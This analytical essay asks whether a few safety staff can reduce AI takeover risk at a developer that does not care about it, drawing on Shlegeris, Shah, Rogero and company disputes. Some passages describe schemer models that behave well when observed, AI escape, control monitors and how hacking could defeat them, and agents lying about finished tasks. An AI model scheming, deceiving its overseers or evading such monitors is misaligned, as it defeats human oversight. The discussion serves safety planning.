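# Can a few dozen safety staff change outcomes at an AI developer that is not concerned about the risk?

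## A few safety staff in a company that does not share their concern

AI safety staff are people at AI companies who try to reduce the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe. Some have "safety" in their job title, and others hold ordinary engineering jobs. They are a small part of the workforce wherever anyone has counted them, and they rarely decide what the company builds or when its products go on sale. Much planning for advanced AI assumes that company leaders broadly share their worries. Some planners think this assumption is too hopeful, and ask what a few worried employees could achieve if their leaders were not concerned.

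### Misalignment and takeover

The main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern system on large amounts of data and reward it for good results, rather than programming its behaviour line by line, so it can have tendencies that nobody chose and that testing misses. In a simple chatbot, the result is bad answers. The stakes rise with a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do. A system that can write software and work unattended on the company's own machines might copy itself to outside computers or weaken the checks on its successors. The hardest case is a "schemer", a system that behaves well under observation because it expects a better chance to pursue its own aims later. Takeover risk is the probability that misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

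Work on these problems needs compute, the processing power used to train, run and study AI systems. Compute is expensive, and safety experiments compete with the next product for it.

Many AI researchers are concerned about outcomes this bad. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The question covered every route to these outcomes, including deliberate misuse, so the answers reflect more than takeover risk.

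A leading developer may do little about the risk because careful development takes time and compute, and the company that does it gets only part of the benefit, since a takeover would harm everyone. In a close race, that gives even leaders who accept the arguments a reason to skimp, and some leaders do not accept them. The record so far gives the pessimists some support. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on, among other things, their preparation for catastrophic loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade in that category, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached danger thresholds.

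Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute issuing the grades has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its fears. It also noted that the grades rest largely on what companies disclose, so a low grade may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. The weakened pledges are harder to dismiss, because the companies had published the original versions.

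### "Ten people on the inside"

*Ten people on the inside*, a post by Buck Shlegeris (2025), is the best-known statement of the problem. Shlegeris works at Redwood, a group that studies "control", which means techniques meant to stop an AI system from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. The post first sorts the conditions under which a developer might handle misalignment into four regimes.

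In the "safety case" regime, developers hold themselves to a standard so strict that the total risk from AI would be minimal if all of them met it. Shlegeris sets the limits at less than a 1% chance that the company's AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model is trying fairly hard to defeat the safety measures. If the model had a 50% chance of trying, the 1% limit would be stricter, because it would allow only about a 2% chance of escape when the model tried. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep developers from working this way.

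The "rushed reasonable developer" would like to be careful but is in a huge hurry, so it carries out safety measures less thoroughly and cannot err on the side of caution. The "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at implementing safety measures and also unwilling to put much effort into them. In an "existential war", a developer is fighting an enemy and considers an AI takeover no worse than that enemy winning, so it would rationally run risks that nobody else would consider.

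The ten people of the title work for a rushed unreasonable developer. The company professes concern about AI risk in general and occasionally talks about the dangers of very capable AI, but it does not take misalignment seriously, and perhaps takes schemers least seriously of all. Like many start-ups, it is a "do-ocracy", where whoever does a piece of work largely decides how to do it. This gives the ten some freedom, but they have very little political capital. The company will keep them only as long as that is easier than firing them, so their work must require few resources and not get in anyone else's way.

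Shlegeris concludes that ten such people are much better than none, and that they could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were really thoughtful. This is a judgement, and Shlegeris does not quantify "substantially". Shlegeris uses it to argue for more research into measures that would work on a tiny budget, out of worry that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a comfortable lead.

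In one of the scenario's two versions, the "irresponsible leader" version, a careless company is clearly ahead. Its ten safety staff are the only people concerned about the risk who can work directly on the most advanced system. Far more concerned people will be outside the company, and Shlegeris suggests that they should help the ten from a distance. A responsible company that is behind might do more good by producing safety research that the leader's staff can copy than by making its own weaker systems safer.

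In the "irresponsible equals" version, several companies deploy powerful AI at about the same time and some of them are careless. Safety staff at a careless company should then work only on stopping their own employer from causing a catastrophe, because colleagues at other companies can do the research that benefits the whole field.

Shlegeris calls it "pretty plausible" that the leading AI company would be irresponsible, and thinks it very likely that, if several companies were about equally advanced, at least some would be this careless. The second claim is easier to accept because it requires only one careless company among several. A commenter on the post pointed out that companies keep important facts about their capabilities private, so a lagging company may not be able to tell that a rival is far ahead. Advice that depends on which of these situations holds may therefore be hard to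 follow at the time.

### What makes a developer unconcerned

Shlegeris's word "unreasonable" covers both incompetence and unwillingness, which have different remedies. A willing but incompetent company needs skilled people, but an unwilling company may already employ them and ignore them. Unwillingness is the harder problem for safety staff, so the useful category is the unconcerned developer, an AI company that may talk about AI risk but will not accept noticeable cost or delay to reduce it.

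This test is based on what the company has given up for safety, such as a release date, a share of its compute, a contract or some convenience for its engineers, and not on what its leaders privately believe.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX has since bought, shows why statements are a poor guide. In its published risk framework xAI (2025) declares that it "seriously considers safety and security". Earlier that year it had released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with what other major developers do, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), companies had to say whether they had a plan for keeping human-level AI controllable, and xAI answered "No". The answer was at least candid,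 and sits oddly beside the framework.

The 2026 reviewers wrote that the leadership of Mistral, a French developer, plays down and at times dismisses the most serious risks. In response, Mistral told Axios that it publishes its models' weights so that customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that leaving such decisions to a handful of companies is itself dangerous. A company can thus be openly unconcerned about takeover because it believes the danger lies elsewhere.

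Lack of concern is also a matter of degree, and a company may give up revenue to reduce one risk but not another. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model. The refusal was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, however, and the same company weakened its pledge to pause.

Shlegeris's scenario depends on the developer being unconcerned about the risk but not hostile to safety staff. An unconcerned developer devotes few resources to safety work or to preventing it. The leaders of a hostile company regard safety staff as opponents and will go to some trouble to get rid of them or keep information from them. An unconcerned developer can become hostile. One commenter on the post suggested that a company might come to see people who worry about misalignment as a constant source of trouble and stop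 hiring them.

A concerned but hurried company is the kind most easily mistaken for an unconcerned one, because outsiders see both ship quickly. Good evidence can persuade the hurried company, but not the unconcerned one, to accept some delay. Recent statements by the leading developers do not settle which kind they are. The 2026 index records that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms, and none committed to stopping first. A concerned company that feels trapped by its rivals would take this position, but so would an unconcerned one, since a promise with those conditions requires nothing of it today.

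### How many safety staff there are

Ten is an illustrative number, and actual headcounts are hard to find. For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers, and Google DeepMind left the question blank. Only Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, gave a figure, which was "10+". Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey.

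*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin from early 2026, cites two people who said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in December 2025 that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, followed in February, according to Fortune (2026). xAI began recruiting for safety posts after a scandal over sexualised images generated by Grok, but in July the index's reviewers still saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

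The widest tally of safety staff comes from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which compares spending on safety roles to a rounding error beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI are in safety roles, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of them are at OpenAI, which would leave about 170 across the other three companies.

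| Developer | Safety staff | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | 2 or 3 | most of 2025 | two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues; no later count |
| Z.ai | 20–30, then "10+" | December 2025, July 2026 | the company's own survey answers |
| OpenAI | about 200 | March 2026 | Mentat, summarising Olson; the company gave no number |
| Anthropic | no separate figure | July 2026 | teams named in the survey, without numbers |
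| Google DeepMind | no separate figure | July 2026 | survey question left blank |
| Meta | no figure | July 2026 | teams named in the survey, without numbers |

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Olson counts "safety" staff without defining the term, and people who filter abusive content do a very different job from people who study misalignment. Z.ai's apparent fall from 20–30 to "10+" may only reflect a change in who was counted. The earlier answer covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, while the later one covered a single "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking the model into giving forbidden answers. It is unclear how many people at Z.ai work on misalignment. The counts also leave out worried engineers in other departments, who may have considerable influence in a do-ocracy.

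The denominators are also flawed, because none of these sources separates research staff from other employees. The 3.4% is therefore a share of all employees, including those in sales and legal. A commenter on Shlegeris's post assumed a company with about 1,000 researchers, so ten people would be 1%. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the whole field, including companies and independent organisations, had about 604 full-time technical safety workers. A team of ten, as in Shlegeris's post, would be several times the size of xAI's 2025 safety team and a twentieth the size of OpenAI's present one.

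### Where the recorded cases come from

Most recorded cases of safety staff winning arguments, losing them or resigning come from companies that say they are concerned about AI risk, especially OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies employ many safety staff, and their internal disputes attract attention. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post announcing researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew 159 million views.

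The record from xAI is thinner, and much of it concerns offensive content. A former employee said that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged", according to a report in The Verge cited in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026). Devin Kim, a former engineer there, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, after he had complained repeatedly about safety and shortly before he was to present his concerns to the leadership (*Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, Bloomberg, 2026). These accounts are some evidence of how leaders treat unwelcome warnings, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a precaution against misalignment that would take little money or effort.

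If leaders who say they fear a catastrophe still refuse an expensive safety measure, leaders who do not fear it will probably refuse it too. Successes at companies whose leaders profess concern are weaker evidence about an unconcerned company, because they may have depended on a sympathetic executive. The reported cases provide little evidence about inexpensive measures, because newspapers report disputes over expensive ones, while a monitoring tool that someone installed without a dispute leaves no public trace. For the same reason, nobody can work out how often safety staff lose by counting the reported defeats.

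The value of a small safety team at an unconcerned developer depends on what its members can do without support from above and how often leaders overrule or replace them. It also depends on whether their presence misleads outsiders or their work speeds up the technology. The case for such a team is the amount of risk it could remove. Each member also has to consider when leaving would do more good than staying, and whether staying could be wrong even if it made a catastrophe less likely.

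## What safety staff could do without the leadership's support

Shlegeris's conclusion that ten safety staff are much better than none depends on several separate claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others. Set out as premises, the argument of *Ten people on the inside* is roughly this:

1. The company lets employees act on their own initiative, so the staff can start a safety project without first winning an argument at the top.
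2. Some measures that reduce takeover risk are cheap and make nobody else's work harder.
3. Ten safety staff have the skill, the access and the compute to put those measures in place.
4. As long as the staff keep to such measures, the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them.
5. The ten therefore remove a good deal of risk that nobody else at the company would have removed.

A low-friction safety measure is one that needs few resources and doesn't make anyone else's work harder. Commenters on the post disagree most sharply about whether any useful low-friction measures exist. How much risk such measures would remove has to be estimated separately.

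### Three kinds of work

Shlegeris says the ten staff have the same options a responsible developer would have: gathering evidence of risk, putting protective measures in place, or doing alignment research. These options need very different amounts of help from the rest of the company.

Gathering evidence of the risk needs the least support, because a team can run an experiment that shows the company's own model behaving badly without changing anyone else's routine. The evidence is meant to make the company more willing to spend on safety. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026), Shlegeris describes the leaders on whom this works best as people who want the same outcomes as the safety staff but think the danger is unlikely. If the evidence changes their minds, they take the precautions willingly and are grateful for the help. Shlegeris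 also expects the evidence to be confusing enough that developers can partly discredit it, and an unconcerned developer has a motive to do so.

A commenter on the 2025 post raised a different problem, which is that a very irresponsible company might stop its staff from publishing such results, or prevent the research altogether, because the findings could hurt its interests. The company might also distrust outside research. The commenter was unsure how to reconcile these points, but they are broadly compatible, since evidence from inside the company would be the most persuasive and also the easiest to suppress. Another commenter asked about whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. Those would get around the suppression, but if the company traced a leak, it would probably stop tolerating the team.

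Protective measures are meant to lower the chance that an AI system escapes or causes some other large problem. They suit a team with little influence because the staff do not have to convince anyone that the system is misaligned, as long as colleagues do not object. However, the measures have to be applied to systems that other people run, which causes most of the practical difficulties.

Shlegeris describes alignment research as aiming for a model that people could defer to with as much confidence as possible. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* defines deferring as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. The paper treats deferring as one of the main strategies for handling AI risk, partly because control stops being feasible once systems are capable enough. Of the three kinds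 of work, alignment research probably depends most on other people. Other teams train the company's main model, so a discovery about how to train it more safely helps only if those teams adopt it.

One commenter suggested that if protective measures and alignment research both prove too ambitious, the staff could look for fail-safe measures, which would not make things go well but might avert some exceptionally bad outcomes. The commenter did not know whether this was realistic.

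### Whether low-friction measures exist

According to Shlegeris, the ten can build measures as complicated as they like, as long as nobody else has to operate them. A measure that is closely tied to other people's work has to be very simple, because colleagues will undo it if it slows them down. Shlegeris writes that thinking this through made control research more appealing, since many control techniques, though not all, keep most of the complexity within one team.

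Rohin Shah, a research scientist on the technical safety team at Google DeepMind, made the most serious objection. Shah wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that do not make anyone's workflow harder. Shah thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complicated production systems (the software that a company runs for real work) are and how many constraints the people who build them already face. Shah later added that the safety staff have to pester other people for information before they can build anything. Another person replied in support of Shah that engineers in a hurry get a system barely working and then move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

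Shah then allowed an exception. The staff might monitor the company's internal use of AI "asynchronously", reviewing AI systems' actions afterwards so that nobody would have to wait for approval. This would still make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, and Shah thought the problem could be overcome. It would be easier still if the staff combined the review with analyses the company wanted for its own reasons.

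This concession is bigger than it may appear, because Shlegeris imagines the ten staff working mostly on internal deployments, the area that matters most to the argument. The exception covers that area only imperfectly, however. Reviewing records afterwards can catch slow or repeated misbehaviour and produce evidence that the staff need for other purposes, but it cannot stop an action that does its damage before anyone looks.

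Shlegeris answered that Shah was relying too much on the experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Shah had already granted that a company might be different if its employees were free enough to act, perhaps to the point of ignoring laws. Shlegeris asked which laws would get in the way of measures for internal use, and the question was left unresolved in the thread. Shah's objection probably applies less to a young company than to an old one with many customers and layers of software. But if employees are free to act, a colleague who dislikes the measure the ten installed is also free to switch it off.

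Another commenter proposed measures that improve the main product, such as catching "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get forbidden answers from a model. The company would benefit from these, so the staff would hardly need its tolerance. But they mainly protect against users, which is a different problem from protecting against a system with aims of its own. The company might also have built them anyway, in which case the ten staff would have made little difference. A team that survives by being useful to the product will keep being drawn towards this kind of work.

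Low-friction measures may also become less effective as AI systems get better at hacking. In a comment on the 2026 Redwood Research post, a reader worried that control researchers had not taken enough account of this. Many monitoring tools have weaknesses that a skilled attacker could exploit. Companies also fairly often test "helpful-only" models, which are trained without the usual refusals, by giving them targets to attack under less monitoring than usual. The reader wanted a set of techniques that companies could easily adopt, but feared that better hacking would undo many of the gains. If that is right, someone has to keep repairing the measures after they are installed, which strengthens the case for having safety staff inside the company but gives less reason to expect much from any single measure.

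### The compute dispute

The ten also need compute, and the replies differ on how much they would get. Estimates usually start from headcount. If the company divided its compute evenly among 1,000 researchers, ten of them would get 1%.

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the safety staff with 3%. The commenter who had argued for this higher figure defended it by saying that many of the team's requests would look reasonable even to people with no interest in misalignment. The commenter's examples were monitoring internal use, adapting a model to give forecasts and advice, and using models to do safety research. Because colleagues could justify these projects in several ways, the staff might get somewhat more than their headcount suggested.

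Shah also starts from 1% but lowers the estimate to perhaps 0.3%, for two reasons. Safety staff have less of a claim to compute than a capabilities team that uses a lot of it. And Shah argues that their work should be worth less to the company than what its other researchers are doing, since otherwise those researchers would already be doing it.

| Share of compute | Who suggests it | Compute per safety researcher, compared with the average colleague | Share of a $10 billion annual compute bill |
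|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Shlegeris | about 3 times as much | $300 million |
| 1% | headcount alone; Shah, for a well-chosen team | the same | $100 million |
| 0.3% | Shah, for an ordinary team | about 0.3 times as much | $30 million |

The $10 billion is a round number for illustration. Another reply made the same point without choosing a dollar figure, by questioning whether a rushed and careless AI company would give 3% of its estimated compute spending to people working on a topic it did not care about. The reply added that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its long-term safety team, in a pledge it did not keep.

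Shah's estimate seems more accurate for an unconcerned developer. Such a company has little apparent reason to give each safety researcher three times as much compute as a colleague working on its next product, and its ordinary budgeting would favor the product. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* lists ways to undermine safety while claiming to take it seriously, and one is to give a team resources in proportion to how much it contributes to profit. A company could do this without meaning to undermine anyone. However, Shah's second reason assumes that the company has already put its researchers on whatever is most useful to it, which a company in a hurry may not have done. If it has overlooked something useful, such as a good record of what its AI systems do all day, the safety staff could offer to supply it in exchange for more compute.

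An experiment that takes a month on 3% of the company's compute, the highest figure, would take ten months on 0.3%, the lowest. That delay could ruin alignment research that has to keep up with each new model, but it would matter much less for a modest review of past activity. Shah does not consider the disagreement central to the dispute, because the staff can do useful safety work with 0.3%. Shah would also raise the estimate to about 1% for a well-selected team, so the disagreement about compute is partly about who the ten people are.

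### Who the ten people would be

Shah doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, but thought a really well-selected ten might do something. Shah was agreeing with a commenter named Zac, who thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of safety staff at such a company. Shlegeris partly agreed, saying that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which Shlegeris called atypical of people in AI safety, though not unknown.

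Safety staff would also need to want the job. According to one reply, staying at such a company is workable for people who can put up with potentially unpleasant surroundings, concentrate on implementing safety measures, and are already preparing to do so. Much of this work is getting code into other people's systems and keeping it there, and people who entered the field to do research may not be good at it or enjoy it. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employers were not cautious enough. Most had found the workplace very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

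The claim about what ten safety staff could do depends on their skills as well as their number. Three people who know whom to ask, and who can present a safety measure as helpful to the team that has to work with it, might achieve more than ten strong researchers who cannot. A company in this scenario may not have such people. A careless company is unlikely to recruit for these skills, so outsiders who advise safety researchers on where to work may have more influence than the company over whether it has such staff.

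### Why the company would put up with them

The ten safety staff can inconvenience their colleagues a little, but only until dismissing them would be less trouble for the company than keeping them. The threat of dismissal also limits how they can use the company's tolerance.

In the 2026 Redwood Research post, Shlegeris describes a better bargaining position. Employees whom the company values press for safer choices, perhaps by threatening to quit, and the company agrees to changes up to a fixed limit on their total burden. The employees ask for the changes that reduce risk the most within that limit. Because they work there, they can also judge whether the company has kept its side of the bargain. This works only if losing these employees would hurt the company. Ten people whom the company barely tolerates could not do it alone, but they might if worried engineers in other departments asked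 for the same things.

Companies also adopt safety measures to satisfy people who know less about the subject, such as employees with vague worries, outside assessors or regulators. They then look for whatever will satisfy these people with the least effort. Suppose two measures would each take a week of engineering time, but one would remove twice as much risk. The safety staff would choose that one, while a company trying to quiet its employees would choose whichever one addressed their complaints.

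For these cases, Shlegeris advises judging a measure by its political feasibility. Cost to the company is an important part of this but may be less than half of it. Feasibility also depends on whether people can easily understand the request, which groups happen to like it, and whether anyone can verify that the company has done it. In the 2025 post, by contrast, low cost and low burden were nearly the whole test. Shlegeris now also favours techniques that still work when a company is not sincerely trying to make them work, and gives this as one reason for preferring control to alignment, since outsiders can check control measures more reliably.

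Shlegeris is now "less into this theory of change" than in early 2025 and more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices for safety, but still thinks it "reasonably likely" that a small number of people using techniques that require little from companies will be an important source of risk reduction. Shlegeris also worries that taking the companies' perspective so often has led to too much thought about how best to use weak influence, and too little about how to bring about major changes. The post does not fully explain this change of view, so it is hard to say how much it should count against the original argument. An unconcerned developer will not make larger sacrifices until someone forces it to, and until then undemanding measures may be all that its safety staff can get.

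### Information barriers

The argument so far assumes that the ten safety staff can find out what the rest of the company is doing. One commenter doubted this, suggesting that the company might restrict information sharing between departments, which the commenter had heard already happens to some extent. The safety team could not then audit risky projects itself and would have to find and persuade someone on each risky team to do it. Instead of carrying out one easy measure, the safety team would have to make dozens of small requests, each of which someone could refuse or forget.

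Shah thought the commenter was wrong to see this as deliberate. In Shah's view, information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, even if the organisation works hard to prevent it. Shah admitted to perhaps generalising too much from Google, but was willing to bet that more employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would mostly agree than mostly disagree.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* uses a thought experiment to show how a company could deliberately keep its employees from recognising a danger. Suppose a company's work carries a 10% risk of human extinction, which none of its employees would accept, but nobody can recognise the risk without knowing three separate facts. The company can give each fact to a different team and make sure the teams rarely talk to each other. It can even keep a team that understands the whole danger if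 it isolates that team and replaces its members before they make friends.

If Shah is right about large organisations, much of this can happen without anyone planning it. That is a problem for Shlegeris's argument, which requires only that the company be unconcerned about the risk and not hostile to its safety staff. Ordinary growth could leave the ten safety staff as poorly informed as a hostile leadership would. The scenario's assumptions about staff freedom and company size also conflict. A small company is more likely to let people act on their own initiative and see what everyone is doing, but the compute estimates assume 1,000 researchers plus other staff, and both freedoms are harder to keep at that size. Accidental barriers are at least easier to overcome, because a colleague who simply hasn't thought to tell the safety team something will usually answer if asked.

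The same commenter raised a more extreme possibility. If AI systems can do most of the work, a company may need only a handful of trusted people, who could build a superintelligent system in secret while everyone else carries on as before. Leaders might do this because they feared leaks or wanted to seize power. The ten would then still work at the company but have no contact with its dangerous work. A protective measure would reach the secret project only if the staff had already built it into systems the project also used and the small group running the project left it switched on. None of the five premises would help much here, and the replies contain no answer to the problem.

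### Research from outside the company

The ten could get help from outside the company, where most people who worry about AI risk will be, so they would not have to invent everything themselves. If ten of the field's roughly 604 technical safety workers were at the company, there would be about 59 elsewhere for each of them.

Outsiders could take over the slow parts of the work. They could develop a technique, test it on their own models to find where it fails, and publish it with code and instructions. The safety staff would then adapt it to the company's systems and install it. Most of the experiments would run on the outsiders' compute, which is another reason the difference between 3% and 0.3% may matter less than it first appears.

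Outsiders are much less able to help with friction. They do not know which changes a particular team would tolerate, and according to Shlegeris, staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. Outsiders may also have tested a technique on a weaker model than the one it has to restrain. Timing matters too. A commenter who favoured weaker but less demanding control techniques over a more ambitious approach wrote that techniques count only if companies deploy them in time.

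Research can also spread between AI companies without a formal arrangement. Shlegeris notes that advances in capabilities already do so through the companies' products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. Safety techniques could spread in most of the same ways, and their inventors usually have less reason to keep them secret.

How the ten should use their time depends on whether their company is alone in the lead. Shlegeris advises them to focus on their own employer and leave shared research to others, which makes sense when rivals are equally advanced. Researchers at the more responsible companies can then do that research just as well, but they cannot install protective measures at the careless one.

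If the careless company is well ahead, only its staff have access to the most capable model and the ability to change the company's systems. Some research may require that model, such as testing whether a technique that worked on weaker systems still works on it. The ten therefore no longer have good reason to give up shared research, and they have to divide their time between protecting their own company and telling outsiders what to work on. This makes outside research more valuable to them, since every technique they can import saves them the time of inventing it.

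### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that useful low-friction measures exist. Even Shah thinks that a tenth of Shlegeris's compute figure would be enough for useful work. The company would tolerate the safety staff mostly because their measures cause little friction, since it has little reason to get rid of people who cost it almost nothing and annoy nobody. Politically skilled staff can reduce friction, but they still need useful measures to install.

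Safety staff could test the claim at their own company with the measure that Shah accepts, reviewing internal AI use after the fact. Almost any such review will last as long as nobody notices it. The staff would learn more when it first inconvenienced a team with a deadline, which might put up with it, get an exemption or have it switched off. After six months, they could work out what share of the company's internal AI use the review still covered, whether that included the most secret projects, and whether anyone had changed anything because of what it found. If the review covered nearly everything and people acted on its findings, Shlegeris's premise would hold at that company. If it covered only the teams that had never minded it, Shah's first reply would be close to the truth.

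## How often safety staff are overruled

Sceptics argue that leaders will overrule safety staff whenever safety conflicts with a deadline or another company interest, so the staff will decide only minor matters. How much of their work this threatens depends on how much of it needs someone else's agreement, because they can do the rest without asking.

### Four kinds of influence

Safety staff are least likely to be overruled when their work doesn't require them to ask anyone for a decision. For example, an engineer might write a program to search last week's records of the company's internal AI use.

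When safety staff give advice, somebody else decides whether to follow it. A researcher may tell the head of product that a model needs another month of testing, and the head of product may launch it without that testing.

Staff who control a required step have a stronger position, because the company's process doesn't allow a model to move forward until that step is done. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for its GPT-6 Astra model. The people who run such an evaluation choose many of its tests and write the result that a leader has to read before going ahead. They may still be unable to stop the leader from going ahead after a bad result.

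Vetoes that bind even the chief executive are rare, and a company can make one ineffective without abolishing it. For example, OpenAI's board had the power to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, but according to the newsletter Tech Brew, Altman's allies have since filled the board.

| Kind of influence | What it takes to defeat it | Effect of a close launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Work nobody objects to | Someone notices it and stops it | Little, unless the work slows the launch |
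| Advice | Someone does nothing | Ignoring the advice becomes the easy course |
| A required step | Someone waives it, shortens it or lowers the pass mark | Less time for the test |
| A veto | Someone removes or replaces its holder | More pressure on the holder |

The sceptic's objection is strongest for advice that would delay a launch or lose revenue, because the company can reject that advice by carrying on as planned. The objection is weakest for work that needs no approval, since a leader would have to make an effort to interfere. Shlegeris's ten people would mostly do that kind of work. They would also give some advice, and might carry out a required step if an earlier scare had led the company to create one.

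### Rogero's four requirements

In June 2025, Joe Rogero, who advises engineers never to take a job at a leading AI laboratory, argued against trying to steer one from within. According to Rogero, a person would have to win a position of influence in an organisation already committed to speed, avoid adopting its outlook, push the whole organisation against its economic incentives, and withstand the backlash long enough to make a difference. Rogero thinks that people have already tried this and failed to overcome the incentives.

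The argument depends largely on the need to meet all four requirements at once. If each had even odds and they were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be one in sixteen. Rogero gives no such numbers, and the requirements are not independent. For example, someone senior enough to be hard to replace is also better able to withstand a backlash. Still, few new employees will meet all four.

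Each requirement can be answered, some more convincingly than others. Staff need a position of influence to change a company's strategy, but not to run a required test or install a monitor that colleagues don't mind. Rogero is also writing about people who are now entering the field, and some worried people are already senior. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination while serving as OpenAI's chief scientist. Rogero could reply that senior people with such views have been at these companies for years, and the companies have kept accelerating.

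It is harder to tell whether staff have avoided capture, because from outside a captured employee looks much like one who has changed their mind for good reasons. Staff can partly protect themselves by writing down what would make them object before they come under pressure. Capture also does less damage to finished work. A monitoring program, for example, keeps flagging the same behaviour even if its author's views change, at least until someone has to update it.

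When safety staff want a company to slow down, the claim about economic incentives is the strongest of the four. It is weaker when the danger also makes the product worse. Customers do not want an AI agent that lies about whether it finished a task, so economic incentives partly support a safety researcher who objects to such lying. Staff also do not always need to move what Rogero calls the "entire organization". Someone who wants one more test before a model goes into internal use may need to convince only the person who schedules its release.

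Measures that inconvenience nobody provoke very little backlash. Rogero's point applies to people who keep asking for expensive things, since they have what Rogero calls a tight budget of professional capital and each fight uses some up. A team could save its capital for a few important decisions, but it would have to recognise those decisions when they came, and might wait too long.

More importantly, Rogero and Shlegeris are arguing about different goals. Rogero doubts that anyone can slow the development of superhuman AI from inside an AI company, and adds that the most reckless company sets the pace anyway. The ten staff Shlegeris describes aren't trying to slow development, so they could still install a useful monitor even if Rogero is entirely right about that. Rogero also doubts that safety work at these companies does much good, but for separate reasons.

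### Disputes at OpenAI and xAI

One of the earliest recorded disputes was over a contract. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands in 2019. The top item was a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed the company to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building human-level AI, and to help it instead. Altman agreed. As OpenAI was closing an investment deal with Microsoft that June, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not remember this. Amodei had more standing than most safety staff ever will, and he had the chief executive's agreement, but that agreement did not hold once it conflicted with the Microsoft investment.

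The best-known dispute is over computing power. In mid-2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves, and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company then had. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, amid resignations. Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

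These percentages may be shares of different totals. The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's compute later doubled, keeping the promise would have taken 10% of the new total, which is still five times the higher reported figure. The reported share is also close to what Shah and Shlegeris guessed for a company that had promised nothing.

OpenAI's leadership did not really contest the complaint. Jan Leike, who had led the team with the company's chief scientist, wrote on leaving that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, TheBlaze reported. The promise had given the team a claim on resources, but a leader still had to approve each batch of chips. In practice the team could only advise, and its requests competed with the next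 product every time.

A company can also rush a required safety test to meet a deadline. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* (July 2024) cites an anonymous source who told the Washington Post that OpenAI rushed through its safety tests before a launch and celebrated the product before making sure it was safe. If that is accurate, nobody had to overrule the testers, because the company ran the tests it had said it would run but left too little time for a bad result to change anything.

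xAI is closer to the unconcerned developer of Shlegeris's scenario, and its record looks different. If the account in Devin Kim's lawsuit is true, xAI dismissed Kim before the warnings reached the people with the power to accept or refuse them. The release of Grok 4 without a safety report suggests something similar. Where a report is part of every launch, staff can at least argue over its contents. At a company that skips the report, safety staff may lose few formal disputes simply because the company has few occasions for one.

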